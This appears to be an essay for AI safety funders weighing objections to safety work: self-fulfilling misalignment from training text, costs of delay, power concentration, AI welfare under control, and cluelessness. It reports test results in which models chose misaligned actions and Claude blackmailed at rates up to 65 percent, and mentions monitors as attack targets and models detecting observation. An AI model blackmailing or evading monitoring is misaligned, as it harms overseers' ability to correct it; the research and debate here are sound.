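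The researchers also found a better method, which was to train an experimental model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. Training on about 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of these conversations reduced misbehaviour on the tests as much as training on 85 million tokens of near-copies of the tests, and the resulting model did better on a broader assessment. In this case, safety research produced the misleading score, but it also explained what was wrong with the score and partly fixed the problem.

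Christiano doubts that superficial fixes prevent deeper ones. He thinks a company that couldn't use RLHF to remove a visible problem would find another quick fix or use RLHF later. This seems right about companies in a hurry to release a product, but it is less convincing about regulators and the public, who mostly see the published score and can't examine the model themselves.

Outside review, such as METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, is the obvious protection against false reassurance. Someone with this worry has a reason to fund more of these reviews and fewer new tests that companies can train their models to pass. The objection applies to alignment training and evaluations and has little to do with protecting models from theft.

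A commenter on the list raises a related danger of AI control. Security software often needs wide access to the systems it protects, and intruders have long used that access to get in. A monitor that can read everything an AI does, and stop it, would also be an attractive target. Developers can reduce this risk with careful engineering, but they have to count it among the drawbacks of control.

### Writing about dangerous AI

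Some of the text that language models learn from describes AI systems that deceive people and seize power. A model might learn from this text that AI behaves this way. In 2025 Alexander Turner called this possibility self-fulfilling misalignment. If it happens, researchers who publish detailed accounts of treacherous AI are making such AI more likely.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four small language models from scratch and varied only the text about AI. One model read ordinary web text, and another read web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two read ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1 percent of the total, that showed an AI behaving badly (for one model) or well (for the other) in a high-stakes situation. They then asked each model to choose between an aligned and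 a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios, only some of which the added documents covered.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios the added documents covered | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The third row comes closest to testing the objection, and the effect is small. The extra documents about bad AI raised the misaligned choices by 6 points in the scenarios they covered and made no difference in the others. After all four models had been trained further to act as assistants, the model trained on the documents about bad AI chose misaligned actions less often than the model trained on ordinary text. However, the harm lasted when Tice and colleagues added the bad documents only towards the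 end of the original training.

The second row looks worse for people who write about AI risk, but the filter removed far more than their work. It removed over 9 percent of the text, including text about AI in general and about fictional villains such as HAL 9000. Nobody has measured how much of the 14-point difference comes from safety research.

The effect may also be weaker in stronger models. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment with a model about the size of its o4-mini, using 230,000 of the same documents and then training the model to reason. On questions like those in the original experiment, the model trained on documents about good AI still did better than the one trained on documents about bad AI, but by less. The gap mostly disappeared in realistic conversations, where both models did at least as well as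 one trained on neither set. When the models had to carry out tasks, all three did about equally well on average. In one test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on documents about bad AI did better than the one trained on documents about good AI. OpenAI suggests that training on descriptions of failures may help a model learn to avoid them.

On the other hand, Kutasov and colleagues think Claude's blackmail came largely from expectations about AI in its original training text. In a similar test, the AI misbehaved more when they gave it a name other than Claude, as if it were no longer Claude but an AI in a story. They think the model probably learned what to expect of such an AI from science fiction. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and on stories about admirable AI systems reduced the blackmail rate from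 65 to 19 percent.

Stories about AI seem to affect how models behave, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that safety writing does more harm than good. The list's author left the concern off the main list for roughly this reason, since models are also trained on a great deal of other text and later training strongly discourages bad behaviour. Developers can also counteract the effect cheaply by adding stories about good AI to the training data, although the models trained on such text in Tice and colleagues' experiment scored 2 to 4 points lower on average in tests of general ability.

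It makes sense to be more careful about publishing detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning. Tice and colleagues note that such accounts could help the model detect when somebody is watching. AI control researchers could still publish them for people to read, and ask companies to keep them out of the training data.

### What delay would cost

Some critics think AI safety work does more harm than good because it could delay AI's benefits. If AI brings great wealth and cures for most diseases, people who could have been saved will die in each year of delay.

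Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept in exchange for faster economic growth. Jones, an economist at Stanford, imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10 percent for each year it runs but has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in each of those years. Society should keep running it until

**value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption = growth rate ÷ annual risk of extinction**

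In this example the right side is 10 and the left side is about 6 in the United States today, so the AI is worth running. As people get richer, another purchase matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the left side rises until it reaches 10.

How long that takes depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. If every doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount, society should run the AI for 40 years. By then people would consume 55 times as much as they do now, and humanity would have faced a 33 percent chance of extinction. If the benefits level off sooner, society should stop after four and a half years, having faced a 4 percent chance of extinction. With an annual risk of 2 percent, the right side is only 5, so society should never turn the AI on.

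Longer lives raise the acceptable risk more than greater wealth does. In a second version of the model, where the AI carries a single risk at the start, society should accept a risk of up to 4.9 percent if the benefits of wealth level off. If the AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100, the limit rises to 29 percent.

Jones's method adds up the well-being of everyone, including people not yet born, but gives less weight to later years. It also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Jones notes that many people would disagree, and that their view could justify more caution. Giving the future more weight can justify either more caution or less. In a version where AI makes people infinitely rich, the added weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7 to 3 percent if nobody lives longer.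 If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 percent, because later generations would live longer too.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only people alive now. He assumes they have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, medicine might keep everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence today has a probability x of killing everyone, people would have an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 years left, which is more than 40 as long as x is below 97 percent. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

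The 97 percent figure compares launching today with never launching at all, so it is easy to misuse. When Bostrom assumes that safety improves with time, waiting is often better, but usually for months or a few years, not decades. Under many assumptions, the best option in his model is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before using it widely, since researchers will learn fastest when they have the real system to study. He also finds that giving extra weight to the worst-off people strengthens the case for an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and often less time to wait.

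These results depend heavily on whose lives count. Bostrom cites his 2003 work, which showed that for someone who cares equally about all future generations, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct. The results also assume that people have no other route to much longer lives. He accepts that waiting 50 years might make sense if one started to look achievable, but he doesn't estimate how likely that is.

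Neither paper gives a donor much reason to stop funding technical safety research. In Bostrom's model, faster safety progress lowers the risk and can make a long wait unnecessary. Safety tests are also useful if developers act on the results. Jones leaves safety research out of the calculations, but notes that it might be best to delay AI until the risk is lower. Houlden's 2024 extension of *The AI Dilemma* adds a six-month pause that reduces the annual risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. Depending on the other assumptions, the pause makes the future as much as 3.27 percent more valuable or roughly 0.4 percent less valuable. The case against delay therefore applies mainly to campaigns to stop or slow AI, and most strongly to the indefinite halt that MIRI wants.

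In Jones's model, safety research can also raise the total risk of extinction by making AI safe enough that society chooses to use it. Suppose the research cuts the annual risk from 2 percent to 1 percent. If each doubling of consumption is equally valuable, society goes from never using the AI to running it for 40 years, and the total risk rises from zero to 33 percent. Jones's planner would regard that as a great success, but someone who cares mainly about avoiding extinction would think the research had made things worse.

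People who object to RLHF complain that safety work speeds AI up, and people who fear delay complain that it slows AI down. They can't both be right about the overall effect of the same grant. If RLHF brought AGI three weeks closer, someone who shares the values in Bostrom's paper should count that in its favour. At the 170,000 deaths a day that he cites, over 3.5 million people die in three weeks, and superintelligence might save many of them. People who want AGI soon would see a campaign that delays it by three weeks as harmful, but people who fear AGI would welcome it. So a donor can't combine the two complaints into a stronger case against the field. Both groups could still reject the same grant for different reasons. A licensing law, for example, might delay new medicines and also drive dangerous research into secret military projects.

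### Who gains power from safety rules

Rules can do harm even if they don't affect how fast AI develops. A compulsory audit may cost a small company almost as much as a large one, so safety rules can protect the leading companies from competition. Large companies can also afford to help shape the rules. Lawmakers can respond by exempting small developers, which makes sense as long as only large ones can build the most dangerous systems. If training becomes much cheaper, lawmakers will have to choose between burdening small companies and leaving some dangerous models unregulated.

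The larger worry is about governments. Bostrom lists ways a pause could go wrong, several of which concentrate power. If the pause exempts national security, AI research may move from companies to the military, where outsiders see less of it and a small group might use it to stage a coup. Enforcing a pause could also require a control apparatus strong enough to push the world towards totalitarian rule. If some countries cheat, the least scrupulous ones may end up ahead. And if chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, AI may advance dangerously fast once it ends.

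Milder policies have problems too. Bostrom warns that badly designed regulation could fill people's time with paperwork, leaving less for reducing real risks. The list's author adds that campaigners can turn people against their own cause, and points to the dilemma Ngo describes between centralising and spreading control of AI.

Karnofsky thinks this problem extends well beyond lobbying. He argues that most work that touches policy either centralises or decentralises power, and that even alignment research affects policy, because its results influence what lawmakers believe is possible. He adds that someone can do great safety work and still cause harm by annoying the wrong person. If he is right, hardly any branch of AI safety avoids this risk. But a technical paper usually affects who holds power much less than a campaign for an international treaty does.

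The natural response is to be more selective about policy grants. Bostrom himself notes that calls for a pause could do some good even if they fail, for example by making governments more willing to pay for safety research as an alternative. A donor who fears concentrated power could fund whistleblower protection but not a worldwide system for enforcing a pause.

### Human tyrants and mistreated AI

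Some critics accept the usual account of what safety work does but dispute that it is good. If alignment research and AI control succeed, the most powerful AI systems will never refuse an order from the people in charge of them. The list's author thinks that human takeover might be worse than AI takeover, and that much safety work makes human takeover more likely relative to AI takeover.

Someone might think human rulers would be worse than an AI with strange goals, because rulers can be cruel and vengeful while the AI might just be indifferent to us. But a tyrant, unlike such an AI, would probably have some use for other people. The comparison also depends on what the rulers would do with the distant future, which is even harder to predict.

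Even someone who thinks human takeover is worse than AI takeover shouldn't automatically oppose alignment research. If it is twice as bad, preventing an AI takeover does harm on average only when the chance of a human takeover happening instead is above 50 percent. Many people who want to prevent AI takeover expect a much better outcome in which nobody takes over. The objection applies mainly to alignment research and AI control, and it supports spending more on preventing extreme concentration of power.

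The other moral objection is that AI systems may be able to suffer or have interests that matter. AI control could then be a serious wrong, because it involves watching a system constantly, deceiving it in tests and preventing it from acting on its own aims, possibly in millions of copies at once. If AI systems can have good lives, human extinction might also be a smaller loss than most safety funders assume, because something of value would survive us. This would make preventing an AI takeover less beneficial, but not harmful.

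Nobody knows whether any AI system has experiences, and it would be reckless to let one take over the world because it might have them. People can lift restrictions once they understand these systems better, but they probably couldn't reverse a takeover. They can also respect an AI's interests while preventing it from seizing power, as they can with other humans. But this defence assumes that people will lift the restrictions, and companies that depend on obedient AI workers will have a strong reason not to.

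The list's author also worries that control could make AI more dangerous. If powerful AI behaves like a character in a story, treating it as a prisoner may teach it to resent its guards. Kutasov and colleagues found that teaching a model why some actions are better was more effective than just training it on examples of good behaviour, so developers may not have to rely on restraint alone. The study didn't test whether restraint makes a model hostile, but researchers could test this with today's models. A donor worried about this could fund that experiment, or research on the welfare of AI systems, before deciding whether to stop funding control.

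## Nobody can tell whether the work helps or harms

Several people who have spent years on the problem doubt that anybody can tell whether AI safety work helps or backfires. They think it has so many effects, in so many directions, that nobody can be confident about the total. They don't claim that the work is harmful on balance. They disagree with both the critics who think it backfires and the defenders who think it helps, because both groups assume that somebody can tell.

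### Odds barely above even

Karnofsky made his "worse than 51/49" remark in an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, after he had moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, asked whether someone choosing a project could be 60 percent confident that it would do more good than harm. Karnofsky thought not, at least for people who want to improve the whole future over billions of years. He expects their confidence to move closer to 50 percent with each new argument they learn, until it reaches "50+ε%", barely over half.

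Karnofsky was more optimistic about smaller aims. Wiblin suggested 60/40 odds that work on alignment, interpretability or security would look worthwhile in 20 to 50 years, and Karnofsky found that more reasonable. He added that malaria nets would also be very close to 50/50 if people judged them by their effects on all future generations. But he thought AI had a further problem, that people with different theories of the danger work against each other, whereas in global health nearly everyone wants fewer children to die of preventable diseases.

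Wiblin objected that doubling every safety project at once would surely be better than a 51 percent bet. Karnofsky agreed, because the errors in many projects partly cancel. He still thinks AI is probably the most valuable thing to work on, though not by "orders and orders of magnitude". *Why Even Experts Don’t Know What to Do About AI Risk* (Brinkman and colleagues, 2026) reports that he sees a 49 percent chance that his actions are making things worse. This is a paraphrase, according to a note to the article, and it leaves out the timescale. The same article reports that Jesse Clifton stepped down as executive director of the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2025 for similar reasons.

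A grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund, speaking personally in an online discussion, similarly doubted that any project meant to improve the long-term future could have more than perhaps a 60 or 70 percent chance of doing more good than harm. A grant to persuade a senator to back a bill, for example, helps only if many guesses about politics, companies and technology all turn out right. The grantmaker warned readers not to rely on the exact figures and thought ten years of reflection might change them a lot.

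The grantmaker hoped that many slightly favourable bets would add up. Suppose a fund makes 100 independent grants, each of which does one unit of good or one unit of harm. If each has a 60 percent chance of doing good, the total is positive about 97 percent of the time. If each has a 51 percent chance, the total is positive only about 54 percent of the time, and the fund would need roughly 10,000 grants to raise that to 97 percent. Real grants are riskier than this, because one terrible grant can cancel the good that all the others do, and grants that depend on the same mistaken view of AI fail together. The grantmaker sympathised with people who had given up on AI and turned to reducing suffering in the next few decades, but thought they were wrong.

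### Arguments that reverse a plan

Karnofsky and the grantmaker were at least willing to give odds. Some philosophers think that even this is too much.

Bostrom uses the term "crucial consideration" for an argument that would change the direction of a plan, not just its details. Suppose someone persuades people to eat less beef to reduce animal suffering, then learns that those people are eating chicken instead. It takes many chickens to replace one cow, so the campaign may have increased suffering. Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, suggested this example in *AMA*, an online question session in July 2026. He thinks past reversals are evidence that there will be more.

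The person who had asked for an example wasn't so sure, recalling that people in effective altruism used to talk a lot about finding new crucial considerations but had lately mostly refined arguments they already had. DiGiovanni replied that people had often known about a danger in general terms but given it too little weight because they hadn't worked out how it would happen.

In 2016 the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguished two kinds of ignorance about distant effects. In what she called simple cluelessness, there is no more reason to expect the effects to be bad than good, so they cancel out. Stopping to chat with a stranger, for example, may change which children exist centuries from now, because small delays affect who meets whom and when they conceive. In complex cluelessness, there are reasons to expect the effects to be good, reasons to expect them to be bad, and no clear way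 to weigh them. Malaria nets, for example, may change the size of a population, and a larger population has both advantages and drawbacks.

### DiGiovanni's argument

In a 2025 series of essays, DiGiovanni argued that complex cluelessness affects every choice people make for the good of everyone who will ever live. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, reduces the argument to three premises:

1. To prefer one action on impartial grounds, you need some reason to expect that an ideal reasoner in your place would give it the higher expected value.
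2. If your picture of the consequences is too coarse, you have no such reason, and choosing a single number would be arbitrary.
3. Everyone's picture of the consequences across the whole future is too coarse.

It follows that impartial concern for everyone gives nobody a reason to prefer any action to any other.

DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, calls the underlying problem unawareness. Nobody has thought of every possible future, and the ones people have thought of are vague. His example is a misaligned AI that seizes power and might then turn everything into paperclips or leave people 1 percent of the reachable universe. One way of weighing these outcomes gives the paperclips an 80 percent chance, and another gives them 20 percent. If the paperclip future is worth 0 and the other is worth 1, a takeover is worth 0.2 on the first weighting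 and 0.8 on the second. DiGiovanni sees no good reason to pick one of these numbers or their average, so he keeps the range.

He argues that dividing the future into finer categories doesn't help much, because there are soon too many to manage and each one is still vague. People also can't assume that the futures they have thought of are typical of the rest, because they notice possibilities that interest them, that their friends discuss, or that make their own projects look good.

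On his rule, one action is better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every reasonable weighting. Two actions can be compared even if their ranges of expected value overlap. For example, a grant worth between 1 and 10 is better than one worth between 0 and 9 if it is worth 1 more under every weighting. He suspends judgement when each action has the higher expected value under some weightings.

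DiGiovanni applies this to AI control. He considers four futures, in which power goes to a rogue AI, to benevolent humans, to malevolent humans, or to none of these. The value of control work is the change it makes to the probability of each future, multiplied by how good that future is. In one of his examples, control makes a rogue AI future 2 percentage points less likely, a benevolent one 1 point more likely, a malevolent one 0.1 points more likely and anything else 0.9 points more likely. If those futures are worth 0.7, 2.0, −0.2 and 0, the result is

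**(−0.02 × 0.7) + (0.01 × 2.0) + (0.001 × −0.2) + (0.009 × 0) = +0.0058**

If the benevolent future is worth only 0.2, the result is −0.0122. He also reverses the answer in two other ways.

| What differs between the two estimates | Better case | Worse case |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolent human rule is worth 2.0 or 0.2 | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |
| Control makes a rogue AI future 0.5 points less likely or 0.5 points more likely | +0.0005 | −0.0045 |
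| The probability taken from rogue AI goes to benevolent humans, or mostly to other futures, such as a great war | +0.0010 | −0.0003 |

DiGiovanni openly made these numbers up because he thinks nobody has grounds for more precise ones. A reader who thinks a benevolent human future is clearly better than a rogue AI future can reject the worse case in the first row. Greaves and MacAskill, whom he quotes, think any reasonable estimate would have work on AI risk saving more than 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni thinks they underestimate how badly such work could backfire.

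A pause in AI development poses the same problem. *From Cluelessness to Clarity* (2026), a reply to DiGiovanni, weighs the extra time to prepare against the dangers of cheating and of a rush of advances when the pause ends. Suppose a pause cuts the risk of catastrophe by 3 percentage points on one reasonable weighting of these effects and raises it by 2 on another. Under DiGiovanni's rule, pausing is then neither better than, worse than, nor equally as good as not pausing. *From Cluelessness to Clarity* proposes choosing the option with the less terrible worst case, but the two options tie on this test because in both worst cases somebody releases a misaligned system.

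### Why this isn't the same as 50/50

Not knowing whether the work helps or harms may not justify giving it a 50 percent chance of helping. DiGiovanni accepts that 50 percent is sometimes the right answer. If you draw a coin from an urn where every coin biased towards black has a twin equally biased towards grey, you don't know which coin you have. But the possibilities mirror each other exactly, so the chance of it landing grey is one half.

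Now suppose a grant does 100 units of good if the coin lands grey and 100 units of harm if it lands black. Its expected value is 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 100 = 0. That is a definite value, and it is below any positive funding bar, so a donor with a better alternative should refuse the grant. But even one extra unit of good, however the coin lands, would raise the expected value to 1 and make the grant better than doing nothing.

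If a grant's value could reasonably be anywhere from −20 to +30, adding one unit moves the range to between −19 and +31. That range still includes zero, so the donor has no more reason to make the grant than before. If the funding bar is 10, the range also includes values on both sides of the bar, so the donor can't conclude that the grant falls short.

DiGiovanni illustrates this with an open letter calling for a pause, which nearly 34,000 people had signed. If the number rose to 40,000, that would be slight evidence in favour of pausing. Someone who had thought a pause exactly as likely to help as to harm should then favour it, but DiGiovanni thinks that someone who was clueless should remain so.

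Practitioners give more definite odds than this. A 51 percent chance of doing 100 units of good, with a 49 percent chance of doing 100 units of harm, has an expected value of +2 units. If the harm would be 110 units, the expected value is about −3, so a project can be more likely to help than to harm and still be a bad idea.

### Acting on a best guess

In August 2026 an online forum for effective altruists held a competition for replies to DiGiovanni. Macroscopic, which also funds AI safety, paid for the prizes, and the announcement said that strong arguments could in principle influence its funding. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett 2026) reports that there were 76 essays. Three won prizes, but the judges withheld a further prize of up to $50,000 because no essay had significantly changed their minds. Their decision is weak evidence that DiGiovanni's argument is sound, because he was one of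 the three judges and Clifton, who had worked with him on related questions, was another. The organisers said they had tried to recruit other experts.

Michael Dickens defends acting on a best guess, arguing that people eat sandwiches even though nobody can list everything that might follow from eating one. Halstead made a similar point in 2019, in the discussion *Andreas Mogensen's "Maximal Cluelessness"*. Arguments for complex cluelessness seemed to apply to Halstead's own interests too, but Halstead still didn't plan to wander blindly into the road.

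DiGiovanni answers that people have plenty of experience with sandwiches and understand roughly how sandwiches affect them, so eating one looks fine however they fill in the missing details. When they consider the far future, whether an action looks good or bad depends on how they fill in those details.

Dickens doesn't see where to draw the line between questions people can put odds on and questions they can't. Forecasters put precise odds on wars and elections without knowing every way they could turn out, and they do better than chance. The far future is harder to predict, but he thinks the difference is one of degree, and that following a guess is better than ignoring it if the guess is even slightly better than chance. DiGiovanni doubts that anyone has shown that guesses about an action's total consequences are better than chance. They might reflect which arguments happen to be popular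 or interesting, and nobody can check them against how the distant future turns out.

Dickens also thinks that the effects nobody has thought of cancel out on average. DiGiovanni replies that each newly discovered effect should change what people expect of the undiscovered ones, and that there is no reason for these changes to balance exactly. A commenter on DiGiovanni's summary called this great news, because anyone who knows which way their estimates are wrong can correct them. But DiGiovanni claims that the evidence supports conflicting corrections, so nobody knows which one to make.

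The philosopher Richard Chappell, in *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, objects that a difficult question is not necessarily hopeless. He thinks it is far too early to conclude that nobody could form a reasonable expectation, however carefully they investigated. DiGiovanni does not quite claim that. He accepted in *AMA* that enough evidence and better theory could in principle end cluelessness, and that very advanced AI might provide them, though he thinks this would be extremely hard.

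Elliott Thornley won first place with an argument that works even if DiGiovanni is right about ranges. Suppose there are two reasonable weightings. Campaigning for a pause is worth +10 on one and −10 on the other, campaigning against it is worth the reverse, and doing nothing is worth −1 on both. Neither campaign beats doing nothing on both weightings, but tossing a coin to choose between them does, because its expected value is 0 on both. On Thornley's view, a donor can therefore rule out any option that isn't best on at least one reasonable weighting.

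Clifton liked the argument but didn't think it gave much support to the options that remain. For example, staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best on one weighting and terrible on another. He also doubted that people could tell in practice which options are never best.

Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, would replace DiGiovanni's yes-or-no rule with degrees of justification. One of his measures divides the difference between two ranges' midpoints by half the sum of their widths. Compared with an option worth exactly 0, a grant worth between −1 and +9 scores 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8, while one worth between −5 and +5 scores 0. This fits the common feeling that one slightly negative estimate shouldn't outweigh many positive ones. But the score depends on where the range ends, and Clifton thinks those boundaries are hopelessly vague. If the bottom of the first range moves from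 −1 to −9, the score falls to 0.

### Agents that learn by acting

Dan Pandori, a software engineer, entered *The Learning Trap* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 wrote the whole essay and the code for its simulations. In the first simulation, computer agents choose among ten possible projects, about half of them harmful, and a safe option worth nothing. An agent that chooses a project sees a noisy measure of how well it went. There were 300 runs of 500 steps each.

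| Agent | How it decides | Average total value |
|---|---|---|
| Best guesser | Uses a single set of probabilities and learns from results | About 661 |
| Free picker | Uses ranges and chooses at random among options that none of the others clearly beats | About 670 |
| Cautious agent | Uses ranges and acts only if a project looks good even in the worst case | 0 |
| Random agent | Chooses any project at random | Near 0 |

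The difference between the first two agents is noise. The cautious agent never acted because its ranges started too wide for any project to look safe, and without acting it never gathered the results that would have narrowed them. The free picker began with the same ranges but narrowed its eleven options to one by the end.

The second simulation removes the feedback. The agent makes a single choice, never sees the result, and has equally good evidence for both options. Here a best guess did no better than a coin toss, and the essay concedes this point to DiGiovanni.

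The third model compares staying in a familiar field, worth 1 unit per step, with trying an unfamiliar one. If the unfamiliar field turns out well, it is worth 2 units per step. If it turns out badly, the agent wastes a step, loses 50 units once, and goes back. Over T steps, exploring yields T units more than staying if it goes well and 51 fewer if it goes badly, so it is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 51 ÷ (T + 51). That threshold is 84 percent over 10 steps but only 9 percent over 500. An agent who can say only that the chance is between 15 and 90 percent should still explore if it has 500 steps. With 100 steps, the threshold is 34 percent, which falls within that range, so the agent can't tell whether to explore.

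DiGiovanni gave three replies in the comments. First, he had never recommended inaction as the default, since he thinks impartial reasons don't favour doing nothing either. Second, learning some new considerations is much easier than learning all the ones that could reverse the answer. Third, nobody knows how many steps are left, and the range of possible numbers may be too wide to show that exploring is worthwhile.

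The last two replies are strong objections to the third model, where one visit reveals everything that matters and the worst loss is limited. A mistake with advanced AI might allow no second attempt. The first simulation is more useful to funders, because it shows how much they can lose by waiting for certainty when they could learn by acting. AI safety work provides some of this feedback. Researchers can find out whether a monitor catches a misbehaving model or whether a training method works outside the test. But they can't observe whether better monitoring improves the next billion years, which is the subject of DiGiovanni's argument.

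### Does cluelessness justify withdrawing the money?

Even if DiGiovanni is right, it doesn't follow that a funder should stop paying for AI safety. Stopping would also have unpredictable effects on the far future, and he denies that doing nothing has any special status. His argument applies equally to any cause judged by its total consequences, including malaria nets and animal welfare. A donor who rejects AI safety because nobody can predict its effects over a billion years, but funds malaria nets because they save lives now, is judging the two causes by different tests.

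The argument favours other spending only if some other reason can decide where the money goes. One proposal, called bracketing, is to set aside the effects you are clueless about and act on the rest. DiGiovanni thinks this would arguably lead people to causes with near-term benefits. The other joint second-place essay in the competition defends a version in which you consider how an action affects each person and ignore the people for whom this is unclear. DiGiovanni found it promising but doubted that it would give much guidance. A donation for malaria nets will probably be good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and they still have a claim to be considered even if the total effect is unclear.

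Some readers have changed their plans anyway. In the comments on *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me*, one reader who works on animal welfare wrote that they would have been significantly more likely to work on AI safety if they hadn't read DiGiovanni's essays. But near-term reasons can also support AI safety, because an AI catastrophe in the next few decades would kill people who are alive now. A donor who cares only about those people doesn't have to decide whether human rule or a rogue AI would be better for the universe in a billion years. The donor still has to judge whether a particular grant would lower or raise the risk, which is hard but only requires looking a few decades ahead.

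Some other moral reasons also favor funding the field. A donor who puts present injustices first may stop funding it, but someone who thinks AI companies have a duty not to endanger the public has a reason to support safety research whatever its effects on the far future.

Saving the money until people know more runs into the same difficulty. *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* argues that learning, at least, should be better than acting at random. DiGiovanni isn't convinced, because people who learn more may do something worse than they would have done otherwise. If he is right, a donor can't escape the problem by funding research on it.

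One response to DiGiovanni is to follow your best guess anyway. If he is wrong, the guess is worth following, and if he is right, impartial concern gives you no reason to do anything else. This argument works for a donor who cares only about the impartial good. DiGiovanni replies that most people also care about other things, such as honesty, compassion and the people around them, and that they can use those values to decide when impartial concern gives no answer. A donor who feels strongly about children dying of malaria today could reasonably choose on that basis, and so could one who fears that today's children will die in an AI catastrophe.

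## How far a risk estimate must fall before money should move

A lower estimate of the risk often leaves a grant above the funding bar. How far the estimate can fall before the decision changes depends on the grant.

### One grant at three levels of risk

Suppose a $10 million grant removes one part in 100,000 of the risk of a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people alive. If the probability of that catastrophe is 50 percent, the grant saves 0.5 × 0.00001 × 8 billion = 40,000 lives in expectation.

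| Probability of catastrophe | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40,000 | $250 |
| 5% | 4,000 | $2,500 |
| 0.5% | 400 | $25,000 |

GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) gives average costs for four programmes, from $3,500 per life saved for vitamin A supplements to $5,500 for malaria nets. A donor whose best alternative is any of these should make the AI grant if the risk estimate is 5 percent and refuse it if the estimate is 0.5 percent. Lowering the estimate from 50 to 5 percent makes the grant ten times less valuable but doesn't change the decision.

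The probability at which the donor should be indifferent is

**break-even probability = cost of the grant ÷ (fraction of risk removed × lives at stake × bar per life)**

The break-even probability for this grant is 2.3 percent if the alternative is nets and 3.6 percent if it is vitamin A. Coefficient Giving's bar of $100 for a year of healthy life gives a similar figure. If the average person would lose 40 healthy years in a catastrophe, that bar is $4,000 per life and the break-even probability is 3.1 percent.

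GiveWell's costs are averages for grants made between 2022 and 2024, and an additional dollar usually does less good than the average one. In 2025 GiveWell generally considered funding opportunities that were at least 8 times as cost-effective as its benchmark, while its average grant was about 16 times as cost-effective. If the last dollar spent on nets also did half as much good as the average one, saving a life would cost $11,000 and the break-even probability would fall to 1.1 percent. Counting years of life instead of lives would raise that probability, because malaria mostly kills young children, who have more years ahead of them than the average victim of a global catastrophe. These corrections matter to a donor who puts the risk at 2 percent, but not to one who puts it at 50 percent.

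The fraction of the risk the grant would remove, one part in 100,000, is a guess, and it affects the result as much as the probability does. If the true figure is one part in 10,000, the break-even probability against nets is 0.23 percent, and the grant still beats nets after both tenfold cuts. If it is one part in a million, the break-even probability is 23 percent, and the first cut rules the grant out. At one part in 10 million, the grant would cost $12,500 per life even if catastrophe were certain, so no estimate of the risk could justify choosing it over nets.

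A donor can check such a guess by scaling it up. The $1.85 billion that funders expect to spend on AI safety in 2026 would pay for 185 grants of this size. If all of them were as effective as this one, together they would remove just under 0.2 percent of the risk. A donor who thinks the whole field achieves much more than that in a year should use a higher fraction, and one who thinks most of the work is wasted should use a lower one.

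Donors are usually unsure about the probability too, and should then use a weighted average of the values they consider possible. A donor who is 90 percent sure there is no risk, but thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the risk is 30 percent, has an average of 3 percent, which is still enough to prefer the grant to nets. To bring the average down to 0.5 percent, this donor would have to become more than 98 percent sure there is no risk. A sceptic can therefore make the donor more confident that there is no risk without changing where the money should go.

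### Dividing a budget between pathways

To decide how much to spend in total, a funder also has to know how quickly the value of extra money falls. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, explained why returns to research might be roughly logarithmic, with each doubling of spending doing the same amount of good. Suppose a field has thirty equally valuable problems, of which ten cost about $1 million each to solve, ten cost $10 million and ten cost $100 million. Each group costs ten times as much to solve as the one before and does the same amount of good.

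Some evidence supports this. Cotton-Barratt notes that the number of new drugs approved in the United States has grown roughly in a straight line while spending on drug research has grown exponentially. But he expects the rule to fail at the beginning of a field, where returns may be higher, and at the end, where they may be lower.

With logarithmic returns, the next dollar spent on a risk pathway is worth the pathway's weight divided by what the field already spends on it. The weight combines the probability of that kind of catastrophe, how bad it would be, and how much of the risk a doubling of the budget would remove. A funder should keep spending on each pathway until the next dollar is worth no more than the bar, so

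**ideal spending on a pathway = weight ÷ bar**

If a funder halves every weight, the ideal total halves and each pathway keeps the same share. If only one weight falls, the total falls and the shares change too. For example, a funder might start with weights of 60 for misalignment, 25 for misuse and 15 for extreme concentration of power, in units where ideal spending on each pathway equals its weight. The funder then decides that the risk from misalignment is a third as high as it had thought. The field currently spends 30, divided in the old proportions.

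| Pathway | Current spending | Old ideal | New ideal | New ideal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 18 | 60 | 20 | 33% |
| Misuse | 7.5 | 25 | 25 | 42% |
| Concentration of power | 4.5 | 15 | 15 | 25% |
| Total | 30 | 100 | 60 | 100% |

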